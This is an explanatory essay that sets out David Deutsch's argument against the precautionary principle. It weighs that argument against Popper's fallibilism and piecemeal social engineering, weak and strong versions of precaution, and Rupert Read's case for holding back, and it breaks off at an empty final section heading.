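# Fallibilism, Error Correction and the Case Against Precaution

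## The argument in outline and the ideas behind it

Fallibilism is the view that any belief, method or institution may be mistaken, and that nobody can make one certain. Karl Popper (1902–1994), a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argued from this that knowledge grows when people guess at answers to their problems and then remove the errors from their guesses. He applied the idea to politics too, recommending limited reforms that a government can check and correct. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist known for his work on quantum computation, has drawn from Popper both a general optimism about what knowledge can do and a case against the precautionary principle, a family of rules for acting against possible serious harm before there is proof of it. Those rules arguably go back to German environmental law of the 1970s, and governments have since written versions of them into many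 international agreements.

Deutsch makes his argument in a book, *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and several shorter pieces. It can be laid out as five steps and a conclusion.

1. All our knowledge is fallible. Any theory, forecast or safety assessment may be wrong, including those that nobody doubts today.
2. People remove errors only by conjecture and criticism. They propose ideas, test them and argue against them, and drop the ones that fail. Testing includes trying things out.
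3. People can achieve whatever the laws of physics allow, given the right knowledge.
4. People can meet dangers that nobody has foreseen only with knowledge and wealth that they have not yet created.
5. Precaution slows the creation of both.

So the presumption should favour going ahead, and whoever wants to hold an activity back should have to make the case for doing so.

Steps 1 and 2 are Popper's. Deutsch added step 3, which rests on his claim that every physical transformation is either forbidden by a law of nature or achievable with the right knowledge, so people could learn to do anything that physics permits. Nat Eliason quotes the passage in his notes on the book, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, Deutsch likewise told John Horgan that the laws of physics are the only obstacle to creating knowledge.

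The plainest source for step 4 is a TED talk in Oxford, where Deutsch (2005) argued that no precaution can avert a problem that nobody yet foresees. He drew a comparison with medicine, where advice on how to avoid a punch does not treat a broken nose, and a profession that studied only prevention would end up with little prevention and few cures. Wealth comes into the step because Deutsch gives the word an unusual meaning. In *The Principle of Optimism*, the closing part of a chapter of his book, he defines it as the repertoire of physical transformations that one is capable of causing. A society that is rich in this sense can do many things at short notice, whatever the emergency.

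Unlike the other steps, step 5 is a matter of degree. A rule that delays one pesticide by a year and a rule against all field trials both slow the growth of knowledge, but the first may do almost no harm. Steps 1 to 4 don't show how much harm a particular precaution does, or whether it prevents more, so the conclusion can only be a presumption. Deutsch seems to accept this, since he allowed in the same talk that there will not be much argument when people know of a coming disaster and can avoid it for less than it would cost them.

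The argument also needs a sixth premise, which the five steps leave unspoken:

6. The correcting process survives the mistakes that people make on the way.

Even if the first five steps are all true, a society could try something whose failure kills the people who would have studied it, or brings to power a government that forbids criticism. The error might be simple and the remedy physically possible, but nobody would be in a position to apply it. Step 2 describes how people remove errors as long as there are people free to remove them, so without premise 6, "we should risk this mistake" does not follow from "we learn from mistakes". Deutsch comes close to this point when he observes that most species and civilizations are gone, and that our survival depends "on whether we create the relevant knowledge in time". Premise 6 is a claim about particular mistakes, so it can easily be true of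 a failed crop trial and false of a nuclear war.

### Fallibilism, scepticism and certainty

Fallibilism is a stronger thesis than the widely accepted claim that people make mistakes, because it allows no exceptions. Deutsch's fullest account of it is an essay in the magazine Nautilus, *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013). He asks the reader to imagine a Catholic who believes that the pope is infallible when he speaks *ex cathedra* (under certain formal conditions). She hears the pope declare that there is no force of gravity. Before she can defer to him, she has to establish that the man was the pope, that he met every formal condition, that her list of the conditions contains no misprint and that she has understood the Latin. She may be wrong about any of these. So even if an infallible authority existed, she would have to rely on her own fallible judgement before she could defer to it.

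Deutsch applies the same reasoning to parents, experts and the evidence of the senses. In his book he calls the opposing view justificationism, the belief that an idea counts as knowledge only if some authority or method has certified it as true, or at least probable. A justificationist who thinks she has secured a theory will try to protect it from change, whereas a fallibilist expects her best theory to contain errors and looks for them. Popper therefore proposed, in a passage that Deutsch quotes in the Nautilus essay, replacing the question of which sources of knowledge are reliable with "How can we hope to detect and eliminate error?" On this view, a patient whose doctor suggests a treatment should ask whether anyone has tried hard enough to find faults in the proposal, including any that arise from what is unusual in his own case, rather than whether he or the doctor is more likely to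 be right.

Sceptics make the opposite error. They agree that knowledge has no secure foundation, but conclude that there is no knowledge. Deutsch replies that the idea of a mistake presupposes a truth that the mistaken person has missed, and that people who can find mistakes can get closer to it. Popper also opposed scepticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he compared science to a building on piles in a swamp. The builders never reach bedrock, but stop driving the piles when they judge them firm enough to carry the structure for the time being. So a fallibilist can cross a bridge or take a medicine without claiming to be certain about either.

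Deutsch's rejection of probabilities is open to dispute, and it affects the argument about precaution. He rejects "probably right" along with "certainly right", arguing that nobody is infallible about probabilities. When he discussed the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that civilization has a 50% chance of surviving the century, he said he did not think probability was the right category. But a fallible estimate can still be useful. An insurer knows that its mortality tables may be wrong and still uses them to set premiums. Someone who gives up probabilities also gives up the usual way of weighing a small chance of catastrophe against a likely benefit, and has little left to decide by except a general presumption one way or the other.

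### Conjecture and criticism

Popper held that scientists begin with a problem, rather than by collecting observations and generalizing from them, because without a problem they would not know what to observe. They propose a theory that goes beyond what anyone knows, deduce consequences from it, and check those consequences against each other and against observation. The theory survives for now if these checks find no false consequence, and is in doubt if they find one.

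Popper's favourite case was Einstein's general theory of relativity. The theory implied that light bends towards a massive body as it passes nearby, which physicists brought up on Newton had reason to think very unlikely. In 1919 the astronomer Arthur Eddington tested the prediction by observing starlight that passed close to the sun during an eclipse, and he reported that the light had bent. Popper was impressed by the risk Einstein had taken, because a negative result would have counted against the whole theory. He contrasted this with the psychoanalysis of Freud and Adler, whose followers could explain any human behaviour, so no behaviour could show them that they were wrong.

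The logic behind the example is that no number of successes proves a universal law, but one real counter-instance refutes it. Popper knew that refutation is less clear-cut in practice, because an apparent counter-instance may come from a faulty instrument or a biased observer. Scientists therefore have to decide which observations to accept, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Popper likened this decision to a jury's verdict, which a later court can overturn. Correction in science therefore also depends on people who are competent to notice a clash between a theory and a fact, free to report it and willing to act on it.

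Eddington's test was also very safe. If Einstein had been wrong, his theory would have been refuted, but nobody would have been harmed. Popper valued science for letting us "let our theories die in our place". Step 2 of the argument also covers riskier trials, such as new drugs, crops, machines and laws. In the Nautilus essay, Deutsch quotes the physicist John Wheeler's advice to make mistakes as fast as possible, then concedes that it fits theoretical physics better than surgery or war, where a mistake can kill. He recommends making the mistakes in theory or in the laboratory whenever possible, and accepts that sometimes it is not possible because the patient is already dying. This advice is sensible, and it is also a form of precaution, because it means looking for errors first where they do little harm.

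### Weak and strong precaution

Writers who attack or defend "the" precautionary principle often have different rules in mind. The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation". The rule excludes only that reason for delay. It does not forbid any activity, and it leaves governments free to compare costs and benefits. Under weak versions generally, people who want precautionary action still have to argue for it.

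Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists met at Wingspread, the headquarters of an American foundation, and agreed on a more demanding version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published the result as *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). This version applies to any activity that "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", even if the harm would not be serious or irreversible. Precautionary measures should follow even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect, and the measures need not be cost-effective. The proponent of the activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof". The statement does not specify what the proponent has to prove, but SEHN explained when announcing it that those responsible for an activity "must vouch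 for its harmlessness". The Sierra Club's *We support the precautionary principle* (2001) made that standard part of the rule, requiring the proponent of a potentially threatening activity to prove it harmless.

Deutsch defines the precautionary principle as "avoiding everything not known to be safe", and calls it blind pessimism. None of these texts goes quite that far. The Sierra Club's policy comes nearest, and the Wingspread statement comes close if its unspecified "precautionary measures" mean a ban. The argument is strong against such a rule, and step 1 is nearly enough to make it. If all knowledge is fallible, nobody knows for certain that a new activity is safe, so a rule that requires certainty forbids everything new.

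A defender of strong precaution can reply that "proof of harmlessness" always meant surviving severe tests, not certainty. Regulators require such tests of a new drug before doctors may prescribe it. Strong precaution then becomes a demand that criticism come before general use. A follower of Popper cannot reject that demand on principle, since he recommends criticism himself. He can only dispute how much testing should come first and who should pay for it.

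The argument has much less force against the Rio wording. Under Principle 15, governments should not wait for certainty before they act, which is close to what a fallibilist would advise. Step 4 does not count against the principle, because it concerns dangers that nobody has foreseen rather than threats that somebody already suspects. Only step 5 applies, because preventive measures use up wealth that people might have needed for something else, and the "cost-effective" condition already requires governments to count that expense. Deutsch made this kind of objection in 2005 to the Kyoto protocol, the treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions. He thought that it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and only postpone the problem a little. Whether or not he was right, a supporter of Principle 15 could have made the same complaint.

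### Two lessons from one premise

Fallibilism alone does not settle whether to go ahead, because the fact that we may be wrong can be a reason either to try things and correct our mistakes or to hold back. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read argues for holding back, though he starts from premises close to Deutsch's. Both hold that nobody can predict the results of future creativity, because predicting a discovery would mean having already made it, and both conclude that the human future has no calculable odds. Deutsch infers that a civilization should create knowledge as fast as it can, to be ready for whatever comes. Read infers that the less people know about a threat, the worse it could turn out to be, and so the stronger the reason to prevent it. He argues that if climate models are unreliable, the outcome may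 be worse than they suggest as well as better, so a sceptic about the models has more reason for precaution. He also calls the default assumption in favour of new technology hubristic, which directly contradicts Deutsch's conclusion.

Read and Deutsch disagree about the stakes. Read confines his argument to situations with a relatively small upside and an open-ended downside. Deutsch thinks the upside of new knowledge is open-ended too, and that the downside of going without it includes every disaster the knowledge would have averted. Read's restriction is reasonable for a pollutant with a cheap substitute, but much harder to apply to a general-purpose technology, where the benefits and harms may both be very large and nobody can list them in advance. Deutsch's appeal to unknown benefits gives no guidance about a specific, known hazard with a modest benefit, so Read's argument is stronger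 in that case.

Holding back can itself be a mistake. Read concedes this when he answers the charge that precaution leads to paralysis: a person who never leaves home for fear of traffic ruins his health, so staying in is not the cautious choice. He also proposes a second-order rule that societies should organise themselves to cope when things go wrong, and Deutsch could accept much of this. Both acting and holding back can cause irreversible harm. If a government bans a new vaccine, it can later lift the ban, but it cannot bring back the people who died while the ban was in force. The surviving society can still count those deaths, blame the ban and repeal it, whereas a mistake that falls under premise 6 leaves nobody able to do that.

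## Popper's piecemeal social engineering

Trial and error can do more harm in politics than in physics, because a failed law or economic plan can ruin lives. Popper worked out how it should proceed in politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) and *The Poverty of Historicism* (articles from 1944 and 1945, then a book in 1957), which he called his "war effort". Both recommend piecemeal social engineering. By an engineer, Popper meant anyone who treats an institution as a means to an end and asks whether it serves that end well. Piecemeal engineers change one institution at a time and correct it as the results come in. Utopian engineers, whom Popper also called holistic, try to rebuild a whole society according to a plan.

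### The method

A piecemeal engineer begins with a problem, as a scientist does. Popper advised starting by "searching for, and fighting against, the greatest and most urgent evils of society", such as poverty, unemployment and disease. The engineer then designs a change to a single institution. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, quotes some of Popper's examples, including unemployment insurance, arbitration courts and educational reform. A mistake in one of these does limited damage, because the rest of society carries on as before.

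The engineer decides what the change should achieve before making it. He then proceeds step by step, "carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved", as Popper wrote in a passage quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*. Where they differ, he adjusts the institution and compares again. Setting the expectation first matters. In science, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Popper wanted researchers to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory, since it is easy to find evidence for almost anything. A minister who promises that free school meals will "help families" can claim success whatever happens, but if she promises that absences will fall by a tenth within two years, everyone can see whether she was wrong.

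Popper applied the method beyond government. He counted selling a new kind of insurance as a social experiment. Generation Online's *Piecemeal Social engineering and the politics of the critical rationalist attack* notes another of his examples, a monopoly cutting its prices.

Popper told reformers to reduce suffering rather than to increase happiness, a view called negative utilitarianism. *Karl Popper: Political Philosophy*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives his reasons. He thought that people who suffer have a claim to help that people who are already doing well lack, and that one person's pleasure cannot make up for another's pain. His practical reason was that people agree more easily about what hurts them than about what an ideal society would be like, so a reformer who attacks an obvious evil needs less force. Focusing on suffering also makes reforms easier to correct,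 because the people who were suffering can report whether a reform has made any difference.

Popper added that nobody may treat the misery of one generation as a mere means to the happiness of later ones. This weakens any argument for imposing serious harm now for the sake of a splendid future. It doesn't undermine Deutsch's point that new knowledge may prevent future disasters, since preventing them also reduces suffering. But Popper's advice works best for harm that people can already see. "Misery is with us, here and now", he wrote, and people can easily leave a danger off a list of urgent evils when it has not yet hurt anyone.

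### Why Popper rejected utopian engineering

Popper's main objection to large-scale engineering was that the sociological knowledge it needs was "simply non-existent". Any reform has unintended effects, partly because people don't behave as its designers assumed. If a government changes one institution and something goes wrong, it has a fair chance of finding the cause. If it changes ten at once, the cause may be any of the ten, or an interaction between any of the 45 pairs. The planners then have to improvise, which Popper called "unplanned planning".

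Another objection is that the planners need enough power to override people who object, because rebuilding a society takes generations and causes a great deal of inconvenience. According to *The Open Society*, the attempt "demands a strong centralized rule of a few" (quoted in the 1951 essay *The Politics of Democracy*). Such rulers tend to suppress criticism, and so lose reports of what is going wrong. If they believe their success is historically inevitable, they may also dismiss the suffering they do hear about as necessary for progress. And since the work outlasts any one ruler, a successor may disagree with the blueprint and start again.

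These two objections reinforce each other. As a project grows, its faults become harder to trace, and the people who notice them become less free to say so. Very large mistakes are therefore the hardest to learn from, even though they do the most harm.

The Soviet economy shows how this can happen. Officials measured the plan's success by the quantity of raw materials that factories used, so workers made sofas bigger and chandeliers heavier, and some chandeliers were in danger of falling from the ceiling. Alexander recounts that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about this in 1957. His remedy was to attach prices to goods, but central planners were to set the prices. The error was conspicuous and Khrushchev wanted to correct it, but the planners still lacked the local information they needed to do so. The collectivization of farming was far worse. The Internet Encyclopedia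 of Philosophy puts the deaths at some 10 million, under a government that ruthlessly suppressed criticism.

When Popper wrote the two books, he classed the Soviet experiments, or at least the early ones, as piecemeal. He still thought of the Russian revolution as progressive, and the outside world did not yet know the full horrors. He later became a firm opponent of Soviet communism. But if Popper misclassified those experiments under his own distinction, other people will find it hard to apply while events are still unfolding.

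### Democracy as error correction

Correcting a policy often means replacing the people who made it. Popper asked how to design institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought this question should replace Plato's question of who should rule, because no answer to Plato's question ("the wisest", "the people") protects citizens from a ruler who turns out badly. He defined a democracy as a system in which the ruled can dismiss their rulers without bloodshed, for instance at a general election. Under a tyranny they need a successful revolution, so in most cases they cannot dismiss their rulers at all. Popper valued democracy because it "provides an institutional framework that permits reform without violence", a reason that doesn't depend on the majority being wise.

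Popper preferred two-party systems for the same reason he preferred small reforms. When a single party governs, voters know whom to blame for a failure, whereas a coalition spreads the responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that even in the United States' two-party system, different parties often control the presidency and Congress, so voters there have trouble assigning blame too.

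An election can correct a mistake only after the damage is done, and only if the next election takes place. Popper knew that a majority might vote for a tyrant. His answer, as Cornelissen (2014) describes it in *Politics between philosophy and polemics*, was that democrats should commit themselves to creating and protecting institutions that prevent tyranny, rather than to whatever the majority decides. Popper also thought it reasonable in politics to adopt "the principle of preparing for the worst", though he treated this as a personal opinion and did not rest his case on it. He warned that a state that plans the economy too much will destroy freedom, and then planning itself, so people should deal with the danger early.

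These are precautionary judgements. Popper never proposed that a country try dictatorship for ten years and compare the results with what it expected, because a dictatorship might imprison the people who should make the comparison. He thought that people had to build institutions to secure the survival of the correcting process (premise 6) rather than take it for granted, and that some experiments were unacceptable because they would destroy those institutions.

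### The argument from unpredictability

Popper's opposition to grand plans also rests on a logical argument against historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a necessary end. Marx's prediction that capitalism would give way to communism is an example. Deutsch and Read both accept a version of Popper's argument. The argument has three premises.

1. Human knowledge grows and changes.
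2. What people know affects what happens in society.
3. Nobody can know today what people will first discover tomorrow, because then they would already have discovered it.

Popper concluded that nobody can predict the course of history. His premises support this only to the extent that history depends on knowledge people do not yet have. That is still enough to reject historicism, because anyone who claims to foresee the final form of society would have to foresee every discovery that could change it.

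Few people would dispute the first two premises. The third is true of the content of a discovery, but less clearly true of whether someone will make one, or roughly when. A drug company can estimate from its record how many of its candidate drugs will pass their trials, without knowing which ones. Such estimates are fallible, and they get worse the less a problem resembles earlier ones, but they are consistent with Popper's logical point.

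Popper also accepted long-range forecasts about isolated and recurring systems such as the solar system. He agreed that societies show trends, but insisted that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. He gave the social sciences the task of predicting the unintended effects of deliberate actions. His piecemeal engineering required some prediction, since the engineer needs an expectation to compare with the result.

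The argument therefore counts against confident forecasts on both sides of the dispute about precaution, but not against looking ahead. Neither the critics of a new technology nor its enthusiasts can know whether anyone will find a remedy for its harms, or find one in time. Some people in this dispute now apply the same reasoning to forecasts of artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual ability.

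### One district or the whole country

An example with figures illustrates the difference between a readable reform and an unreadable one. Suppose a country has 50 similar districts, and in each one landlords evict 400 tenants and let 2,000 homes to new tenants every year. To reduce evictions, the government plans to make landlords take disputes over unpaid rent to an arbitrator before they go to court. It expects annual evictions to fall to 300 per district and new lettings to stay at 2,000.

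The government first tries this in one district. After a year, evictions there have fallen to 300 as expected, but landlords have let only 1,700 homes to new tenants. Both figures are unchanged in the neighbouring districts, so interest rates or a change in the national economy probably didn't cause the fall. When officials ask the landlords, they complain that arbitration takes six months. The government sets a limit of six weeks and watches for another year. The mistake led to 300 fewer lettings, and the government learned from it.

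Now suppose the government introduces the same reform everywhere at once, in a year when interest rates also rise. The country loses 15,000 lettings instead of 300. Every district has arbitration, so officials have nothing to compare the figures with. The government's supporters blame interest rates, its opponents blame the reform, and neither can easily show the other is wrong. Parliament can still repeal the law, so this isn't utopian engineering, but it may repeal a good reform or keep a bad one.

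Trying the reform in one district first also delays its benefits elsewhere. If it prevents 100 evictions per district each year, every year of delay means 4,900 evictions in the other 49 districts that a national law would have prevented. A trial can also mislead. Some landlords may have moved their business across the district boundary, which they could not do under a national law. There may be enough arbitrators for one district but far too few for fifty. So even after a successful trial, the government should treat the national reform as another experiment, perhaps by adding ten districts a year and keeping the rest for comparison.

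### How large may a piecemeal reform be?

Popper set no maximum size for a piecemeal reform, conceding in *The Poverty of Historicism* that "we have put no limits to the scope of a piecemeal approach". He distinguished piecemeal from utopian engineering by the reformer's attitude. The piecemeal engineer keeps an open mind about how far a reform should go, whereas the utopian has decided in advance that a complete reconstruction is possible and necessary. Cornelissen finds this distinction unsatisfactory. Popper wrote that we should reform institutions little by little "until we have more experience", which suggests that with enough experience a wholesale reform could be rational too. In that case, Cornelissen argues, the two methods do not differ in principle, and only the success of an experiment shows whether a programme was desirable.

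Reformers need a standard they can apply before they know whether a reform works, and Popper's reasons for opposing utopian plans suggest a better one than the reformers' attitude. He objected that nobody could trace the faults of such plans and that the planners would silence anyone who reported them. By that standard, a reform is piecemeal if people can see its results and are still able to correct it. This is a matter of degree, and people will disagree about particular cases. But reformers who cannot say what they expect, how they will find out whether it has happened and who could reverse the change do not meet the standard, however modest they are.

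Cornelissen's further complaint, that Popper's method can't determine whether an experiment has succeeded, is harder to answer. Popper separated facts from decisions and held that no fact can prove a decision right. The engineer can report that arbitration prevents 100 evictions and leads to 300 fewer lettings, but tenants facing eviction and people looking for a home may disagree about whether that is a success. Someone has to decide how much harm is tolerable before anyone can say that the experiment has failed. Popper relied here on a willingness to listen to argument and reach a fair compromise, which is sensible but goes beyond anything he could derive from his account of scientific testing.

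Other critics think small steps favour the existing order. Alexander borrows from evolutionary biology the picture of a landscape where each point is a possible arrangement of society and higher points are better. A reformer who accepts only immediate improvements will climb the nearest hill and stay there, even if a much higher one lies across the valley. Some problems are also so entangled that solving one makes another worse. Alexander therefore recommends tackling linked problems together and accepting that things may get worse for a while. His examples are Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the United States and the reforms of Clement Attlee's government in Britain after the Second World War, neither of which tried to rebuild society completely.

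Alexander presents this as a third way that Popper overlooked, but Popper set no limit to the scope of a reform, so he could have accepted a package of linked changes whose results people could interpret. The valley is a more serious difficulty, because a government in the middle of a justified sacrifice looks much like one making excuses for a failure. Popper's demand that reformers state what they expect helps, provided that the government says beforehand how bad things will get and when they should improve. If the government forecast that unemployment would rise for two years and it is still rising in the fifth, the plan has failed by that forecast.

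A more hostile, unsigned essay from Generation Online calls Popper a technocrat with conservative motives who could not imagine that a radical change might grow out of the shared experience of large numbers of people. This is unfair to Popper, who wanted citizens to be able to dismiss their governments and whose reforms included unemployment insurance. But his method does favour existing arrangements, because reformers have to state and test what they expect of a change, while nobody has to do the same for what is already in place. For example, the report on the trial will omit the 4,900 evictions in the waiting districts unless someone insists on counting them.

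### Technologies that spread before anyone can read the results

Suppose a firm invents a food preservative, shops nationwide stock it within a year, and any harm takes ten years to appear. The firm has no plan for society, and each sale is a small private transaction, so if attitude were the test, this would not be utopian. But by the time doctors notice a rise in some illness, almost everyone will have eaten the preservative, and diets and medicines will also have changed. The doctors are in the same position as the officials who introduced arbitration everywhere at once, except that nobody recorded what the preservative was expected to do.

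Popper wrote about planners, so he had little reason to consider a wholesale change that nobody planned. His objection about power may not apply here, at least until the firm is rich enough to resist regulation, but his objection about knowledge applies in full. Selling the preservative is piecemeal for the firm, which can check its profits every month and withdraw the product if they fall, but not for the society that eats it.

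The firm or a regulator could try to make it piecemeal for both by first selling the product in only two districts, tracking buyers' health and keeping records for a recall. But a two-year trial would not detect a harm that takes ten years to appear. They would have to wait much longer, find a quicker laboratory test or admit that general sale is a gamble. Popper's method clarifies that choice but does not settle it, and he left no rule about who should pay for the wait.

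Some of Popper's readers would leave the matter to the market. The independent scholar Brian Gladish argues that Popper's account of how knowledge grows gives good grounds for criticizing his interventionism and defending market freedom. This is plausible for a product like an uncomfortable shoe, where the buyer soon notices the fault and chooses another brand. Many firms can then try different things, and the failures disappear faster than any official could remove them. Buyers cannot correct a harm this way if it takes ten years to appear or falls on somebody else. David Collingridge, who later developed Popper's ideas, was concerned with technologies that are hard to change once their harms are known.

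Under piecemeal engineering, a reformer may act without proof that a reform is harmless, and has good reason to act quickly if people are suffering. But the reformer must leave others able to see and correct any failures. Deutsch can therefore claim Popper's support for a presumption in favour of actions that meet these conditions. Popper's case against utopian engineering is a reason to hold back from actions that do not meet them, even if the proposer is an inventor with no political ambitions. Popper gives much less guidance when waiting would also do great and irreversible harm, because there may then be no small step to take.

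## Deutsch's principle of optimism and his case against precaution

Popper had little to say about cases where waiting would do great harm. Deutsch thinks waiting nearly always does, because it leaves people exposed to dangers they could have learned to deal with. He argues for this in "Optimism", the ninth chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The chapter contains a theory of why people fail, several arguments against precaution and a reply to Martin Rees, who gave civilization an even chance of surviving the century.

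### Optimism as an explanation of failure

Deutsch's principle of optimism is that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge." He describes optimism as "a way of explaining failure, not prophesying success". Suppose a patient dies of an infection. His family may think that a god was punishing him, that medicine has reached the limit of human reason, or that his death was somehow for the best. Deutsch rejects these explanations. In his view, the doctors failed because they did not know enough in time. The explanation matters in practice because people who blame the lack of a drug can look for one instead of only praying. In *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, Horgan still thinks that science has limits, but says Deutsch persuaded him that people can solve problems like poverty and war if they don't accept them as inevitable.

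Deutsch derives the principle from his claim that people can do whatever the laws of physics permit once they know how. A sick body is a physical object, and no law of physics rules out turning it into a healthy one, so every disease has a possible cure. He puts ageing in the same class, but makes an exception for brain damage that has destroyed the knowledge that makes up a personality. This does not imply that anyone will find the cure before the patient dies. In his review *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist Michael Berry (2011) observed that Deutsch's optimism rests on confidence in "people's constructive inventiveness" and not on a Panglossian belief that all is well. Even the extinction of humanity would not refute the principle, because Deutsch could attribute it to something people had not known. The principle alone is therefore no reason to expect a risky project to turn out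 well.

The principle also covers wrongdoing, which many readers find hard to accept. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, an essay sympathetic to Deutsch, raises the case of a con artist who seduces a widow to steal her savings and who seems, if anything, to have too much knowledge. Deutsch believes that people make objective progress in morality as they do in science, so he can answer that the con artist lacks moral knowledge. He admits that his principle would be false without objective moral progress. His answer will not satisfy someone who thinks that people often know what is right and do wrong anyway.

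Even if every evil comes from a lack of some knowledge, it doesn't follow that every addition to knowledge reduces evil, and this weaker point is enough for the dispute about precaution. Chemists may learn how to make a nerve gas decades before governments learn how to keep it from terrorists. The chemists' discovery would create a problem that knowing how to secure the gas would solve.

### Prediction and prophecy

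Deutsch distinguishes prediction from prophecy. A prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead because they understand how the moon moves, and new ideas are unlikely to lead people to change its path. A prophecy is a claim to know what nobody can know yet, especially the effects of ideas that people have not had. A forecast of the world's food supply in a hundred years is a prophecy because it depends on what people will discover about farming.

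Thomas Malthus, the English economist, argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outgrow the supply of food. Deutsch thinks people who worry about overpopulation still make the same mistake. They can easily calculate what each additional person will need at present standards of living, but not what that person will contribute to solving the resulting problems. Deutsch concludes that prophecy is biased towards pessimism, because people can foresee some future problems but none of their solutions.

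Deutsch's argument is only half right, because forecasters leave out undiscovered dangers as well as undiscovered remedies. In 1930 nobody worried that chlorofluorocarbons, then new refrigerants, would damage the ozone layer, so a forecast of their effects would have been too optimistic. Deutsch needs a further reason to think that unforeseen remedies will outpace unforeseen hazards. They have done so for food since Malthus's time, but the impossibility of prophecy does not show that they will in general.

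Deutsch illustrates the right attitude to the unknown with an old story. A tyrannical king has condemned a prisoner to death, but the prisoner gains a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk. When another prisoner asks him why, he replies that within the year the horse might die, the king might die, he might die himself, or the horse might talk. Deutsch adds that the prisoner might also escape, learn a convincing conjuring trick, or persuade the king to repeal the law. Each possibility may be unlikely, but the prisoner needs only one, and he should not plan as if no new idea will occur to him.

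But the prisoner has nothing to lose. A free man who staked his life on the same bargain for a bag of gold would be a fool, even though the same unforeseeable events could save him. So the story supports bold action only for people who are already in serious danger. Deutsch thinks everyone is in such danger, because unforeseen disasters threaten any society that stands still. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from new technology will see modern societies as more like the free man.

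His other example, President Kennedy's decision to send people to the moon, supports his case better. The project needed metal alloys that nobody had invented, so nobody could calculate the probability of success, yet its supporters reasonably expected it to succeed. NASA also proceeded with care. It first flew its rockets without crews, and after a fire on the ground killed three astronauts in 1967, engineers redesigned the spacecraft before anyone flew in it.

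### Blind optimism and blind pessimism

Deutsch contrasts his own view with blind optimism and blind pessimism. Blind optimism, or recklessness, is "proceeding as if one knew that bad outcomes will not happen". His example is the builders of the *Titanic*, who supposedly thought her practically unsinkable. Blind pessimism is his name for the precautionary principle, which he takes to mean avoiding everything not known to be safe. A blind pessimist would respond to the *Titanic* by keeping to existing designs. But ships of those designs sink too, he argues, and they would not exist if earlier shipbuilders had all been blind pessimists.

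Deutsch grants that nobody seriously recommends either attitude as a universal policy, but he thinks their assumptions often creep into people's plans. This concession matters because his definition fits only the strongest precautionary rules, and most disputes about precaution concern weaker ones.

His best reply is that weak rules tend to become strong ones in practice. An official who approves a harmful product may lose her job, but if she rejects a product that would have saved lives, nobody can identify the people it would have saved. This gives her a reason to demand more proof of safety than the rule requires. Critics of European regulation complain that it holds new products to a higher standard than the more harmful products they would replace. This is plausible, and researchers can check it one product at a time. If they confirm it, governments should make regulators count the harm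 that existing products do. But this would not show that people who suspect a particular new product is dangerous are pessimists.

### The historical argument

Almost every past civilization has perished, and Deutsch thinks nearly all could have survived with a little more knowledge, such as better farming, hygiene or weapons. He thinks greater caution about innovation would have saved very few, if any, because most were already very cautious. In a passage quoted in the blog essay *the beginning of infinity optimism* (2017), he describes a pessimistic civilization as one that condemns untried behaviour as immoral because its members cannot see that the gains might outweigh the dangers.

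Deutsch calls a society static if it changes too slowly for its members to notice. He thinks such societies keep their customs by discouraging criticism, so hardly anyone tries to improve on them. They stay poor in his sense of the word, because they know how to do few things. When they meet a problem their customs don't cover, they have no other way to deal with it.

Deutsch also believes a few societies briefly escaped this condition. He calls these episodes mini-enlightenments, and his main examples are ancient Athens and Renaissance Florence. In each, people began to criticize received ideas, and art, philosophy and science flourished. Sparta defeated Athens in 404 BC. Florence came under the influence of the friar Girolamo Savonarola, whose followers burned books and works of art in 1497. In Deutsch's view, only the Enlightenment that began in Europe a few centuries ago has lasted.

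The evidence for this history is thin, and Deutsch partly admits this. "As far as I know, no historian has investigated the history of optimism", he writes, and he calls it a guess that optimism always produced a mini-enlightenment and that pessimism soon ended all but one of them. He claims more confidently that caution left most civilizations defenceless, but offers no systematic count to support it. To test that claim, a historian would have to classify societies as open or static before looking at what became of them. Otherwise, the historian could too easily call a society static because it fell.

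Athens is an awkward case for Deutsch because it was more open and inventive than Sparta but lost to it. The Athenian assembly made one of its worst decisions in 415 BC, when it boldly voted to invade Sicily against the advice of the general Nicias. Athens lost a fleet and an army there. Deutsch could fairly call this blind optimism and say that the Athenians knew too little about Sicily, but he would then be conceding that an open society can ruin itself by a reckless venture, and that more caution would have helped Athens.

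Foragers are another difficulty for Deutsch. Humans foraged for about 290,000 of the species' roughly 300,000 years. Their way of life changed very slowly and has lasted far longer than any civilization. Deutsch can reply that other human species lived in much the same way and died out, and that foragers often suffered from hunger and disease, so nobody should want to survive on those terms. Both replies are reasonable, but the second is about how well people lived, not whether they survived.

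The people who can study the past are also a selected sample, because their societies survived. If people on many Earth-like planets developed 69 powerful technologies per planet, and each technology had a 1% chance of killing everyone there, each planet's chance of surviving them all would be 0.99^69, or about one half. Historians on the surviving half would look back on 69 technologies and no extinction, just as they would if all the technologies had been harmless. Their survival therefore gives them little evidence that innovation is safe.

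In Deutsch's defence, this problem does not affect smaller disasters. If new technology often destroyed the society that invented it, neighbouring societies would have survived to record it, and archaeologists would have found many such ruins. They have found far more evidence of war, disease and drought. This is good evidence about technologies with local effects, but poor evidence about anything that could harm people everywhere at once, since very few past technologies could do that.

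### Are present knowledge and wealth enough?

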